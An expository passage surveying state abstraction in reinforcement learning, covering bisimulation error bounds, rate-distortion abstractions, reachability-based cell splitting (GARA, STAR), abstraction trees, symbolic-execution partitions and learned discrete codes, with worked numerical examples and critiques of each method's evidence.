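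With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound for Q* is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/2. At γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if merged states agree to within 0.005 on values that can reach 100.

Abel and colleagues tested the Q* criterion on five small problems with γ = 0.95, where the limit on ε is 0.025. In Taxi, a grid task in which the agent picks up passengers and delivers them, merging with ε between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without lowering performance. The bound for those settings allows a loss of 16 to 20, out of a maximum of 20. With more merging, performance collapsed suddenly. They attribute this to the task's single goal, since an agent that can't distinguish the states that matter for reaching the goal collects no reward. In a randomly generated MDP with 100 states and many near-optimal policies, the loss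 grew smoothly as merging increased.

These tests show how much merging a problem can tolerate, but not that merging saves work, because the experimenters solved each MDP before grouping its states. They also measured the loss only from the starting state, while the bound covers every state.

### Errors from planning and errors from the cells

A planner that stops early makes errors of its own, which finer cells would not fix. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, separates the two sources in one inequality:

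largest value error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The value error is the gap between V* and the values the agent has computed in the abstract problem. The learning error is the largest change one more round of planning would make to those values, so it reaches zero when the planner has finished. The abstraction error depends on the cells. The abstract model uses certain ground states as stand-ins for the others, and the error is the largest expected distance between any state and its stand-ins.

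This distance resembles the bisimulation metric, but it compares each action with its closest match in the other state. For example, moving a walking robot's right leg while its left foot is planted corresponds to moving its left leg while its right foot is planted, so the two can count as one abstract action. Rosas also allows soft abstractions, in which a state belongs to several cells with different probabilities.

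The proof starts from the fact that if one round of planning in the original problem changes a set of values by at most x, those values lie within x/(1 − γ) of V*. Rosas then shows that x is at most the change from one round in the abstract problem plus the error from planning with stand-ins. The theorem assumes a finite MDP and requires the abstract values to belong to a class for which the chosen distance is valid. This requirement is restrictive for a bisimulation metric, because values that are constant within cells can jump between very similar states on either side of a cell boundary.

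With γ = 0.99 and an abstraction error of 0.05, the value error can be as large as 0.05/0.01 = 5 once the planner has finished. Values themselves can reach 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Earlier in planning, when the learning error is 0.5, the bound is 55, and eliminating the abstraction error would only lower it to 50. When the learning error has fallen to 0.05, the bound is 10, and further planning with the same cells can at best halve it. Rosas's rule is therefore to start with a coarse abstraction and refine it as soon as the learning error falls below the abstraction error.

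By a standard result, an agent that always takes the action that looks best under values with error e can lose up to 2γe/(1 − γ). For the value error of 5 here, that bound is 990, which is too large to guarantee anything. Rosas's inequality is therefore best read as a guide to where the error comes from.

Reducing the error of an abstraction quickly increases the number of cells it needs. If rewards and dynamics vary smoothly, the error is roughly proportional to the width of a cell. The pole-balancing task has four dimensions, so halving the width takes 2^4 = 16 times as many cells. Going from five intervals per dimension to ten raises the count from 625 to 10,000 and lowers the error bound from 5 to 2.5. Lowering it to 0.5 would take more than six million cells.

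### Finer cells need more data

When the agent learns the abstract model from experience, using more cells also leaves fewer samples for each. Suppose it records 100,000 transitions in a task with four dimensions and four actions. With 625 cells, there are 2,500 combinations of cell and action, averaging 40 samples each. With 10,000 cells, there are 40,000 combinations, averaging 2.5 samples each. An outcome that occurs one time in ten will be missing from about three quarters of the combinations with 10,000 cells, but from fewer than one in fifty with 625. The problem is worse with real data because agents visit some regions far more often than others.

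For a fixed amount of data, smaller cells reduce the abstraction error but increase the sampling error. In a four-dimensional state space, halving the width of the cells halves the abstraction error but leaves each cell with a sixteenth of the samples. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so it becomes four times as large. Halving both errors therefore takes 64 times as much data, because there are 16 times as many cells and each needs four times as many samples.

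An agent can take this into account when it decides whether to refine. Rosas cites a method by Ortner that groups states by how uncertain their estimated rewards and transitions still are. Abel and colleagues describe a statistical test by Jiang that chooses between two abstractions by weighing approximation error against estimation error. Rosas's rule has no term for sampling error because Rosas assumes that the planner knows the dynamics.

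### Abstraction as lossy compression

A compressed photograph takes up less space because it leaves out detail that viewers will hardly miss. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication, describes this trade-off between size and quality. The rate is the number of bits in the compressed version, and the distortion measures the loss in quality. A curve shows the least distortion possible at each rate.

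The rate of a state abstraction is the information that the cell gives about the ground state. If each state belongs to one cell, the rate equals the entropy of the cells, −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), where p(c) is the share of time the agent spends in cell c. Four equally common cells have a rate of 2 bits. If the agent spends 97% of its time in one of them and 1% in each of the others, the rate is only 0.24 bits, though a table would still need four rows.

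Abel measures distortion by how far an abstract policy departs from an expert's policy, π_E, and looks for the φ and π_φ that minimize

H(S_φ) + β E[ KL( π_E(· | s) ‖ π_φ(· | φ(s)) ) ]

Here H is the entropy of the cells, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The expectation is over the states the expert visits. β sets the weight of the divergence relative to the entropy. At β = 0 only compression matters, so all states can share one cell, and larger values of β favor more cells.

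Abel traced the curve in Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid with walls and doorways, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. With one cell, the best policies the algorithm found lost about 0.45 in value. With two, it found a policy nearly as good as the expert's. Beyond that the curve is almost flat, so adding more cells preserves detail that matters little for this task. The algorithm finds only local optima, so the best possible curve may be lower. The result also depends on the expert, because states the expert seldom visits contribute almost nothing to the distortion.

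Abel ran Q-learning in Four Rooms with abstractions built using different values of β. After 100 episodes, the agent did best with a middle setting, β = 1, and worse with both coarser and finer cells. Over 1,000 episodes, Q-learning on the original states eventually overtook every abstraction, because the cells had ruled out some of the better policies. The placement of the cells matters too. Lunar Lander is a simulated landing task whose state consists of eight numbers, including the lander's position and angle. Q-learning found good policies for it with cells learned from examples of good behavior, but did not find them with a naive discretization in the episodes available.

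Rosas applies the same theory with a bisimulation-style distance as the distortion, and compresses actions as well as states. Raising β produces progressively finer abstractions, and the refinement rule determines when to move to the next one. The tests used small problems with γ = 0.95 and known dynamics. The table gives the fraction of state-action pairs that each method kept, measured for the adaptive method when its policy first became optimal.

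| Task | State-action pairs | Exact bisimulation | Exact, with matched actions | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms, with a changing goal | 1,664 | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 |
| DoorKey: fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | 1,165 | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 |

Exact bisimulation merged nothing in any of the three tasks. The adaptive rule could keep less because it allows wrong values as long as the policy is right. In Four Rooms most of the reduction came from merging states, and in Taxi from merging actions, since picking up and dropping off matter in only a few places. The adaptive fractions are effective sizes calculated from information. A rarely used label counts for less than a common one, so the fractions don't give the number of rows a table would need.

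Rosas also tested rings of two to seven computers that an operator keeps running by rebooting one machine at a time. As the ring grew, the agent needed a smaller fraction of the information about states and actions to reach 99% of the full-resolution return. The abstract states kept a good deal of information about how many machines had failed and which failed machines were next to each other, which a human operator might also use.

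All of this evidence comes from problems with at most a few hundred states. Rosas compares the methods by the number of planning updates, which leaves out the computation of the distances and the abstractions. The runs also applied the refinement rule to the average distortion over all state-action pairs. The theorem concerns the worst state, so the inequality does not guarantee the results.

### Worst cases and averages

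Worst-case bounds are often loose because they assume that the states in a cell differ by the full ε, that the errors at successive steps all have the same sign, and that the agent keeps meeting the worst states. The cart whose reward is its position divided by 10 is an extreme case. With γ = 0.9, two states in one of its twenty cells can be almost 1 apart, so the bound of Abel and colleagues allows a loss of nearly 200. But the cart's value cannot exceed 10, and its actual loss is zero because it has only one action.

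An agent can also act well with inaccurate values, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. Abel and colleagues prove that abstract action values are off by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the agent still picks the best action in any state where that action's value exceeds the next best by more than twice this amount. Where the gap is smaller, the agent may choose a worse action, but this often reduces its return only slightly.

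Practitioners tend to run the abstract policy in the original environment and compare its return with that of a policy trained on the full state. To train the abstraction itself, they average the mismatch over recorded experience. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) do this in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, where a high-level policy sets goals for a low-level one using a learned continuous code for the state. In the simplest version of their theorem, the loss in return is at most 2γR_max ε/(1 − γ)^2, where R_max is the largest reward and ε is the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the effect of an action and the effect of the best substitute that a goal can produce. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, guaranteeing a loss below 1 would require an ε of about 0.00005.

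Nobody can compute that maximum from a limited set of recordings, so Nachum and colleagues minimize an average over stored experience. On several simulated navigation tasks, the resulting codes led to better policies than earlier methods. The bound helped them choose what to minimize, but the trained system has no guarantee.

The average distortion can be small even when the distortion in one state is large. Rosas shows that the worst-case distortion is at most the average divided by the smallest probability assigned to any state in that average. With 10,000 equally weighted states, an average of 0.001 allows a distortion of 10 in a single state. If the agent seldom visits that state, its average score will barely change, but anyone who uses the discrete model to verify a trained policy has to account for the distortion.

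## Splitting the state space by where the policy leads

Refinement starts with a few large cells and splits only those whose states behave differently from one another. When an error affects only a few states, this requires fewer cells than making every cell smaller. Methods differ in what they count as different behavior, and that choice determines where they place the boundaries.

### Splitting on a counterexample

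A general scheme for this, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), comes from software verification, where Edmund Clarke and colleagues published it in 2000. *$S^3$* (2026) uses it as a baseline on several systems, including a simulated car with a trained neural-network controller. A program searches the coarse model for a path that violates a desired property, then checks whether the original system also violates the property. If not, the path is spurious, and the program splits cells along it until the path disappears or the program reaches a fixed limit on splits.

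For the cart that reverses at each end of its track, the loop starts with ten unit intervals that ignore direction. These are too coarse to prove that every cart eventually reaches [9, 10), because they allow spurious paths, such as one that alternates between [4, 5) and [5, 6) forever. Splitting [4, 5) by direction removes that path, because a cart that has just moved left into [4, 5) keeps moving left. Other spurious paths remain, such as one that turns around in [3, 4). The proof succeeds once the program has split every interval except the last, which gives nineteen cells.

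A related loop can build the abstraction itself. In *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025), a learner fits a candidate abstraction to a finite sample of states, and a verifier then searches the whole continuous space for a state where the candidate fails.

These loops need a description of the system that a program can check, but a reinforcement learner usually has only its own experience. Dadvar, Nayyar and Srivastava (2022), in *Learning Dynamic Abstract Representations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it is hard to search for counterexamples when the transition function is unavailable. In a stochastic system, a single path also may not be enough to refute a claim about probabilities. One proposal they cite uses a small MDP as the counterexample instead of a path.

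### Cells that lead to the same place

GARA (Goal Abstraction via Reachability Analysis) replaces the missing description with a neural network trained on the agent's experience. Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2023) introduced it in *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis* and described it more fully in *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Set-Based Reachability Analysis*.

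The agent has a high-level policy that picks a cell as a goal and a low-level policy that picks actions to reach it. The high-level policy chooses again after k steps, or sooner if the agent arrives. Because the number of cells is finite, Q-learning with a table is enough for the high level. The low level uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table.

Write R_k(G, G′) for the set of states the agent can be in if it starts anywhere in cell G and follows the low-level policy toward cell G′ for k steps. GARA looks for cells such that, for each pair,

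R_k(G, G′) ⊆ G′ or R_k(G, G′) ∩ G′ = ∅.

The condition for leaving G whole is that either every state in G leads into G′ or none does. If only some do, the high-level policy cannot determine whether G′ is a sensible goal from G, so G has to be split. This condition ignores rewards and compares states only under the policy for reaching G′, whereas bisimulation compares rewards and next cells under every action. The fuller account states only that every state in G leads into G′. Read literally, that would require every cell to lead to every other within k steps, which is impossible in a large maze.

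At the start, one cell covers the whole state space. The agent reaches it from every state, so the condition holds and GARA has no reason to split the cell. GARA therefore makes its first split with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups of points. This split separates the states that the agent has visited often from the rest, and the high-level policy can then choose the unexplored part as a goal. GARA uses the same clustering whenever the agent has failed to reach the cell it was aiming for.

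### From a forward model to a split

Once the agent has reached a goal, GARA trains a forward model, F_k(s, G′), which predicts the agent's state after k steps toward G′. In the experiments k was 5, roughly the number of steps needed to leave a room, and the network had two layers of 16 neurons. GARA waits until the model's prediction error stops changing, which it uses as a sign that the low-level policy has settled.

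The forward model makes predictions for single states, but the condition concerns whole cells, each with infinitely many states. AI2, a verification tool that Gehr and colleagues published in 2018, takes a box of possible inputs and computes, layer by layer, a set that contains every output the network could produce from that box. The set usually also contains outputs the network can't produce. Suppose two neurons each pass on the input x unchanged and the output neuron subtracts one from the other, so that the output is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic records only that each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so it gives an output range from −1 to 1. For x between 0 and 0.5, the range shrinks to −0.5 to 0.5. Halving a box therefore also makes the analysis more accurate.

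GARA then measures how much of the computed set R lies in the goal:

r = volume(R ∩ G′) / volume(R)

GARA counts the box as reaching the goal if r is above an upper threshold, and as not reaching it if r is below a lower threshold. If r is between the two, GARA halves the box along one dimension and analyzes both halves in the same way.

Suppose the goal is everything to the right of x = 5, the cell runs from 0 to 4, and the policy moves the agent 3 units to the right. With exact analysis, the reached set is [3, 7] and r = 0.5, so GARA halves the cell. The left half leads to [3, 5], where r = 0, and the right half leads to [5, 7], where r = 1. The new boundary at x = 2 exactly separates the starting states that lead to the goal from those that don't.

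Suppose Ai2's set extends too far on each side by a quarter of the box's width. For the right half it is [4.5, 7.5], so r = 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83. If the upper threshold is 0.9, GARA halves this box too. After each split, the piece next to the boundary again has r ≈ 0.83, so the splitting never ends. An upper threshold of 0.7 would accept the box immediately, but GARA would then also accept boxes in which some states actually miss the goal, so its cells would satisfy the original condition only approximately.

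GARA splits only the cells the agent set out from during the last episode. A split can make an earlier cell unstable, because states in it that used to lead to one cell may now lead to two. Classical partition-refinement algorithms would then split the unstable cells too, and continue through the whole state space. Zadem and colleagues found no advantage in doing this when the reachability relation is an estimate, so they leave further splits to later episodes.

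### The maze experiments

Zadem and colleagues tested GARA in simulated mazes where the state consists of four numbers, the agent's position and velocity in two dimensions. The agent accelerates up, down, left or right, and earns a reward only at the exit. They ran each method 20 times and compared GARA with four alternatives:

- a fixed partition that they drew by hand
- a high-level policy that chooses individual states as goals
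- the same design with a recurrent network that carries information from earlier steps
- HIRO, a hierarchical method that also uses individual states as goals but corrects old experience as the low-level policy changes

In a U-shaped maze, GARA's success rate began to rise earlier than that of the hand-drawn partition and approached the same level. None of the other methods learned the task in the same number of steps. These results are good evidence that a small set of regions helps when rewards are rare, but weaker evidence that the reachability analysis helps, because the experiments didn't include a version of GARA that splits regions by a simpler rule.

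In one randomly chosen run, clustering had separated the left half of the maze from the right after 1,000 steps. By 10,000 steps, GARA had split the left half by height and by horizontal velocity, and by 30,000 it had also divided the right half around the exit. Only the top-left region was split by velocity. An agent there has to get through to the right half, and one that is already moving right is better placed to do so. A uniform grid would have needed the same velocity boundary in every region.

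Zadem and colleagues found that the partition from the U-shaped maze also helped GARA in other mazes. In a four-room maze, GARA learned faster with it than from scratch and did nearly as well as with a new hand-drawn partition. It first refined the left side to fit the narrower openings, then the right side to fit the new walls. HIRO gained nothing from reusing its high-level network. In a larger N-shaped maze, GARA did better with the transferred partition than with the hand-drawn one, whose middle region was too coarse for the low-level policy. When the start and exit of the original maze were swapped, GARA needed no new splits. With the transferred partition, it learned faster at first than from scratch but ended at about the same level.

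### Where the splits go wrong

Ai2's computed set covers everything the network might predict, but the network may be wrong about the maze. A cell that passes the test can therefore contain states that miss the goal, even with a threshold of 1. When the computed set only partly overlaps the goal, the overlap may also consist entirely of points the network would never predict. A second estimate that errs on the small side would help distinguish real overlaps from false ones. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) computes both kinds of estimate from data, one set of cells that includes everything the system could reach and another that includes only cells it can reach.

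Boxes fit some boundaries badly. Whether a moving cart can stop before a wall depends on the square of its speed, so the boundary between safe and unsafe states is a curve, which boxes can only approximate in steps. Halving the step size doubles the number of boxes along a curve in two dimensions and multiplies the number along a surface in four dimensions by eight. Zadem and colleagues expect boxes to be insufficient in higher-dimensional problems.

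The partition also depends on a policy that is still being learned. The condition refers to the best low-level policy, but GARA only has data from the current one. A steady prediction error shows that the policy has stopped changing, but the policy may still be poor. If the agent has settled into pushing against a wall, the forward model will predict this accurately and GARA will base cell boundaries on the failed behavior. Later training may fix the policy, but the algorithm has no step that merges cells.

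The worst problem arises early on, when the cells are few and large and the high-level policy may pick a goal too far away for an untrained low-level policy to reach. Unless the agent reaches that goal, it cannot collect the data needed for a better partition, and GARA cannot propose a closer goal.

### Intermediate goals

Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2024) address this in *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation* by adding a third policy. Their method, STAR, has a Commander that picks a cell every 30 steps, a Tutor that picks a nearby state as a subgoal every 10 steps, and a Controller that acts at every step. The Commander's reward comes from the task. The Tutor gets more reward the closer the agent is to the center of the chosen cell, and the Controller gets more the closer the agent is to the subgoal. The Controller can therefore make progress toward a distant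 cell long before the agent first reaches it. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) explains that cells are kept at the top level because a discrete set of goals leaves less to explore.

STAR refines its cells much as GARA does, with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.01 and a minimum piece size. Its printed formula divides the overlap by the volume of the goal rather than that of the reached set, although the explanation describes GARA's test. When a cell splits, the piece that reaches the target cell starts with the highest value the Commander has stored for choosing that target from any cell, and the other piece starts with the lowest. The Commander can therefore use the new boundary immediately.

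Zadem and colleagues also bound what such a partition costs. They assume a deterministic environment, a reward equal to minus the distance from the task's goal, and a largest possible distance R_max that the agent can cover in one step. They compare the best policy that aims for exact states with the best policy that aims for cells. The best route has m subgoals, k steps apart. Each subgoal must lie in a different cell, each of these cells must lead into the next within k steps, and rewards within the last cell must be nearly equal. If no two states in any of these cells are more than B apart, the values of the two policies differ by at most

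(1 − γ^(mk+1)) / (1 − γ) × (k R_max + B)

The bound comes from comparing the two routes step by step. After every k steps, both are in the same cell, so they are at most B apart. In between, they can move apart for half of the k steps, but must then come back together by the next shared cell. Each route covers at most R_max per step, so the extra gap is at most 2 × (k/2) × R_max = k R_max. The first factor accounts for summing these gaps over the whole route with discounting.

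If the agent moves at most 0.2 units per step, k is 30 and B is 8, the bound allows a gap of 30 × 0.2 + 8 = 14 units at every step. STAR's first test maze is a square 24 units wide, where no two points are more than 34 units apart, so the bound would rule out only very poor routes. A second theorem shows that finitely many refinements produce a partition that meets the conditions if the cell around the task's goal is suitable from the start. Both theorems assume exact knowledge of which cells lead where, but the forward model does not supply it.

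The tests used a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, with 30 state dimensions and eight continuous controls. In Ant Maze, the robot must walk around a bend to an exit. In Ant Fall, it must push a block into a chasm to make a bridge. In Ant Maze Cam, the route opens only after the robot has faced a camera. Over 10 runs per method, STAR reached higher success rates in fewer steps than every alternative. GARA could not solve even Ant Maze, which supports the explanation that distant goals had limited its performance. HRAC, which learns whether pairs of individual states are within reach of each other, failed on Ant Fall and Ant Maze Cam. LESSON, which builds goals from slowly changing features, failed on Ant Maze Cam, where the robot's orientation matters but can change quickly.

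STAR partitioned only the features that the experimenters chose for its Commander and Tutor, not all 30 dimensions. These were two coordinates in Ant Maze, three in Ant Fall, and two coordinates plus three orientation angles in Ant Maze Cam. HIRO and HRAC also rely on such a selection, but LESSON does not. The results therefore show that reachability splitting works in up to five well-chosen dimensions of a complicated body. The splits fell in sensible places, with smaller cells around the tight corners of the maze and, in Ant Fall, new boundaries in height above the pit.

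### Splitting where value estimates disagree

An agent can also find cells to split without a forward model, by checking whether its value estimates are consistent. Dadvar and colleagues start with one or two intervals for each state variable and run Q-learning over the resulting cells. If the agent's success rate stays too low, they freeze the policy, run several more episodes, and record the value computed for the chosen action each time the agent passes through a cell. A large spread in these values means the same action has turned out well from some parts of the cell and badly from others. The method then picks the variable that contributes most to the spread and cuts its range into equal parts.

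Their example is a four-by-four grid with a pit at (2, 2) and a goal at (4, 4). The reward is −1 for each step, −10 for the pit and +10 for the goal. The method starts with four cells, each two squares by two. The cell with the pit has a large spread for moving right, because that move leads into the pit from one square but not from the others. The cell with the goal has a similar spread, so the method splits these two cells first.

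The splits form a conditional abstraction tree, in which each branch covers part of one variable's range and later splits apply only within that branch. In a taxi task, the tree can divide the map finely around the passenger before the pickup and around the destination afterward, while a fixed grid would need small cells in both places all the time.

Dadvar and colleagues compared the tree method with several others over 10 runs per task. In an office delivery task on a 36-by-36 grid, it succeeded almost every time after about 2,000 episodes. PPO, which trains a neural-network policy directly, reached about 80% success after 2,500. On a 64-by-64 version of the pit problem, the tree method reached 100% within 4,000 episodes, while every alternative stayed below 20%. In a 30-by-30 taxi task, it reached nearly 100% in 12,000 episodes, while Q-learning on the original states reached about 75%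 in 20,000. In the one continuous task, the tree method learned only slightly faster than PPO.

These trees may not suit a new goal because they group states by value. The reward affects GARA's cells only indirectly, by determining where the agent goes.

### Choosing how precise an action must be

Nayyar, Shah and Srivastava (2025) extend the trees to actions with continuous parameters in *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions*. An action such as left(d) moves the agent left by a distance d, so the agent must choose both a direction and a distance. Their method, PEARL, gives each cell a separate tree of intervals for the parameters of each action. In the middle of a room, the agent might choose any distance between 0.25 and 0.5, while beside an obstacle it might need one between 0 and 0.1. To execute an abstract action, the agent picks a number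 at random from the interval.

PEARL also changes the test for splitting. Early in training, value estimates are all close to their starting point of zero, so they show little spread even in badly mixed cells. The temporal-difference error δ, or TD error, is more informative at this stage. It is the gap between a stored value and the target toward which Q-learning moves it. PEARL scores each pair of cell c and action a by

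H(c, a) = β × SD(δ) + (1 − β) × SD(V)

where SD is the standard deviation and V is an estimate of the value of each visited state in the cell. It starts with β = 1 and lowers β by 0.02 at each refinement, so the emphasis shifts gradually from errors to values. The pairs with the highest scores determine what to split next.

The flexible version of PEARL clusters the visited states in a cell by the same two signals, then trains a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to draw boundaries between the clusters. The resulting cells need not be boxes, because these boundaries can be slanted or curved and can follow the edge of an obstacle.

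Nayyar and colleagues tested PEARL on office delivery, a pinball game, transport between cities and a robot soccer task, with 50 runs per method. Both the flexible version and one limited to equal splits did better than MP-DQN and HyAR, two deep-learning methods designed for parameterized actions. HyAR learned a useful policy only in soccer, and MP-DQN did not learn one in any task. However, the experimenters had removed both methods' hand-designed starting weights, so the comparison shows only how well they learn without that help.

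In soccer, the flexible version took about 23 minutes of computing time on one processor core or chip without a graphics card, compared with about 5 hours for MP-DQN and 43 hours for HyAR, which both used graphics cards. The office task took PEARL about 57 minutes and each of the others more than four days. The final partitions ranged from 254 cells for city transport to 1,768 for pinball. Using only the spread of values gave fewer cells in every task but worse performance.

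### Reading the boundaries from the program

When the environment is a computer program, its source code shows where the rules change. SymPar, a method by Ghaffari and colleagues, finds these places by symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns such as x and y instead of numbers. At each "if", the analysis follows both branches and records the condition for taking each one. Each complete path through the program yields a path condition, which describes all the states that follow it.

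In SymPar's example, a mouse moves one unit at a time in a ten-by-ten room with cheese at (10, 2) and a trap at (10, 1). For a move to the right, one path condition is x + 1 = 10 and y = 2, which leads to the cheese. Changing y = 2 to y = 1 gives the condition for stepping into the trap. Moving right has seven path conditions, moving up has five, moving down has six and moving left has two. Two states belong in the same cell only if they follow the same path for every action, so SymPar combines one condition for each action. That gives at most 7 × 5 × 6 × 2 = 420 combinations, and a constraint solver discards those that no state can satisfy. The solver also supplies an example state from each remaining cell, so training can begin even in tiny regions that random starting points would almost never hit.

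The number of cells depends on the branches in the program, not on the size of the space. The navigation task in the experiments had 51 cells whether the room was 10 or 1,000 units wide. The cells can also have curved boundaries, as in a braking task where the conditions relate position to the square of velocity. Because SymPar does not use a policy to create the cells, retraining the agent does not make them outdated.

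Ghaffari and colleagues compared SymPar with equal tiles and with CAT-RL, a method based on conditional abstraction trees. The table shows the share of training episodes that succeeded, with the number of cells in parentheses.

| Task | SymPar | Equal tiles | CAT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with obstacles and a trap | 74.9% (33) | 6.0% (10,000) | 63.0% (154) |
| Navigation to the cheese | 13.2% (51) | 0.0% (64) | 1.7% (100) |
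| Braking before an obstacle | 89.1% (81) | 82.0% (81) | 34.0% (127) |
| Driving an underpowered car uphill | 82.2% (70) | 59.4% (81) | 78.7% (16) |
| Random walk past a hole | 61.2% (184) | 6.5% (196) | 41.8% (52) |

The comparison with tiles is more informative, because the numbers of cells are almost equal in the four continuous tasks, so the advantage must come mostly from where the boundaries lie. The comparison with CAT-RL depends heavily on the setup. On a 64-by-64 grid with pits, CAT-RL succeeded in only 2.7% of episodes in Ghaffari and colleagues' tests, whereas Dadvar and colleagues report complete success with their trees on a grid of the same size. Ghaffari and colleagues limited CAT-RL to the time that SymPar needed and used a wide range of starting states, which they say makes CAT-RL's partitions grow.

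They also checked whether states in the same cell are alike. In three tasks, they started the trained policy from five states in each of five cells, and the total rewards within a cell varied by at most 0.3% of the mean. The policy has to take the same action throughout a cell, so this test could miss states for which different actions would be better.

A program's branches are only a rough guide to which differences between states matter. Two programs that simulate the same environment can give different partitions if they express the rules differently. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of branches, so on a complex simulator SymPar has to stop early and put all unexplored states into one cell. The physics of pole balancing, by contrast, is a single formula with no branches, so SymPar puts every state into one cell, and a policy based on that partition can't respond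 differently when the pole is falling left than when it is falling right.

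## Learning discrete codes with neural networks

A camera image of the pole and cart contains thousands of pixel values, but none of them is the pole's angle. Splitting the range of any single pixel gives almost no information about which way the pole is falling. With images, a neural network therefore has to find both the useful variables and the cells that divide them.

Most networks that learn discrete codes share a basic design. An encoder turns the observation into a short list of numbers, z. A discretizing step replaces z with one of finitely many codes. A transition model predicts the next code from the current code and the action, and a loss measures how wrong this and other predictions are. Training adjusts all these parts together to reduce the loss. Afterward, observations with the same code form a cell.

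### Turning numbers into codes

Vector quantization, which van den Oord and colleagues brought into deep learning in 2017, keeps a list of vectors called a codebook and replaces z with the nearest entry. The network learns the entries during training. Finite scalar quantization (FSQ) uses a fixed grid instead. Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, apply

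round( ⌊L/2⌋ × tanh(z_i) )

to each number z_i, where L is the number of levels. If L = 5 and z_i = 0.9, then tanh(0.9) ≈ 0.72, doubling gives 1.43, and the result rounds to 1. Nearby codes on the grid come from similar encodings, which helps with continuous quantities. Scannell and colleagues found that such codes worked better for controlling simulated robots than one-hot codes, in which every pair of codes is equally far apart.

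A finite set of codes can still be very large. Scannell and colleagues use pairs of numbers, one with five levels and the other with three, so each pair has 15 possible values, and ten pairs would have more than 500 billion combinations. Simulating a few steps ahead is still possible, but nobody could list or read all the cells.

Rounding causes a problem for training, which relies on gradients, the rates at which the loss changes as each number in the network changes. Moving 1.43 to 1.44 leaves the rounded value at 1, so the gradient is zero and the encoder learns nothing. The straight-through estimator computes

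z + stopgrad( round(z) − z )

where stopgrad tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant. The value of this expression is round(z), but its gradient is the same as if no rounding had taken place. If a larger value would reduce the loss, repeated small updates can push 1.43 past 1.5, where the code changes. The gradient is only approximate because it ignores the jump.

A relaxed variable avoids the jump during training. For a single bit, the network computes a score l, adds random noise g, and outputs sigmoid((l + g)/τ), where τ is the temperature and the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If l + g is 0.5, the output is 0.62 at a temperature of 1 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering τ gradually makes the output nearly binary. The version that chooses among several codes is called Gumbel-Softmax.

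Experience with the two techniques is mixed. Attali and colleagues found that Gumbel-Softmax was necessary in a four-room grid, because an ordinary softmax produced cells spanning several rooms. In *Learning a Symbolic Planning Domain through the Interaction with Continuous Environments*, Umili, Antonioni and colleagues report that agents trained with Gumbel-Softmax improved for a while but never reached the target reward. The researchers switched to using discrete values for predictions and continuous ones for gradients.

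### What the loss preserves

Suppose a robot sees a room as a grayscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. Half of the images show a key, which covers nine pixels and differs from the floor in brightness by 0.8. Half of the images, independently of whether they show the key, are dimmer by 0.1 at every pixel. The robot needs the key to open a door, but the lighting doesn't affect anything it does.

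An autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a compressed code. If the code leaves out the key, the best guess is halfway between key and floor, so the squared error is 9 × 0.4² = 1.44. If the code leaves out the lighting, the error is 4,096 × 0.05² = 10.24. An autoencoder with a one-bit code therefore reduces its loss most by recording the lighting rather than the key.

Latplan is an early system that learns planning symbols from images by reconstructing them. Asai and Fukunaga (2017) introduced it in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, and Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) extended it in a journal version with the same main title. Latplan trains on unlabeled pairs of images from before and after an action. One autoencoder turns each image into a list of bits, and another groups the changes between bit lists into action symbols. Later versions produce operators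 in PDDL. Given start and goal images, an off-the-shelf planner searches over the bits, and the decoder turns the plan back into images. For one 15-tile sliding puzzle, Latplan used 200 bits and fewer than 400 action symbols to find an optimal 14-step plan.

Reconstruction suits sliding puzzles because the tiles fill the picture, so the details that matter for planning also account for most of the pixel error. Latplan also needs training images sampled uniformly from the environment, which is often hard to arrange, and it must be retrained whenever a new object appears.

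Biza, Platt and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference*, replace the picture with values and transitions. They first train an ordinary deep Q-network, then train an encoder whose output z must predict that network's action values. Another part of the loss rewards encodings that look as if a small MDP had produced them. This part is a hidden Markov model with K abstract states, each of which generates encodings around its own center, and a table of transition probabilities for each action. Training maximizes

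E[ log p(Q | z, a) − β log( q(z, z′ | s, s′) / p(z, z′ | a) ) ]

where q is the encoder's distribution over two consecutive encodings, p(z, z′ | a) is the hidden Markov model's, and β sets the balance between prediction and compression. In the room, the key stays in the code because it changes the value of walking to the door, while the lighting changes no value.

The trained tables form an abstract MDP, so a planner can solve for a new reward without more training. Biza and colleagues prove that the best solutions are bisimulations if the environment is deterministic, the model has enough abstract states and several other idealized conditions hold. They tested the method on simulated depth images of objects on a four-by-four grid. Using a model trained on stacking two objects, the planner could also place them in a row or diagonally, with success rates of about 98%, compared with 19% and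 15% for random actions. Using a model trained on stacking three objects, it placed three in a row only 41% of the time. Goals had to appear in the training data, since otherwise they had no abstract state of their own.

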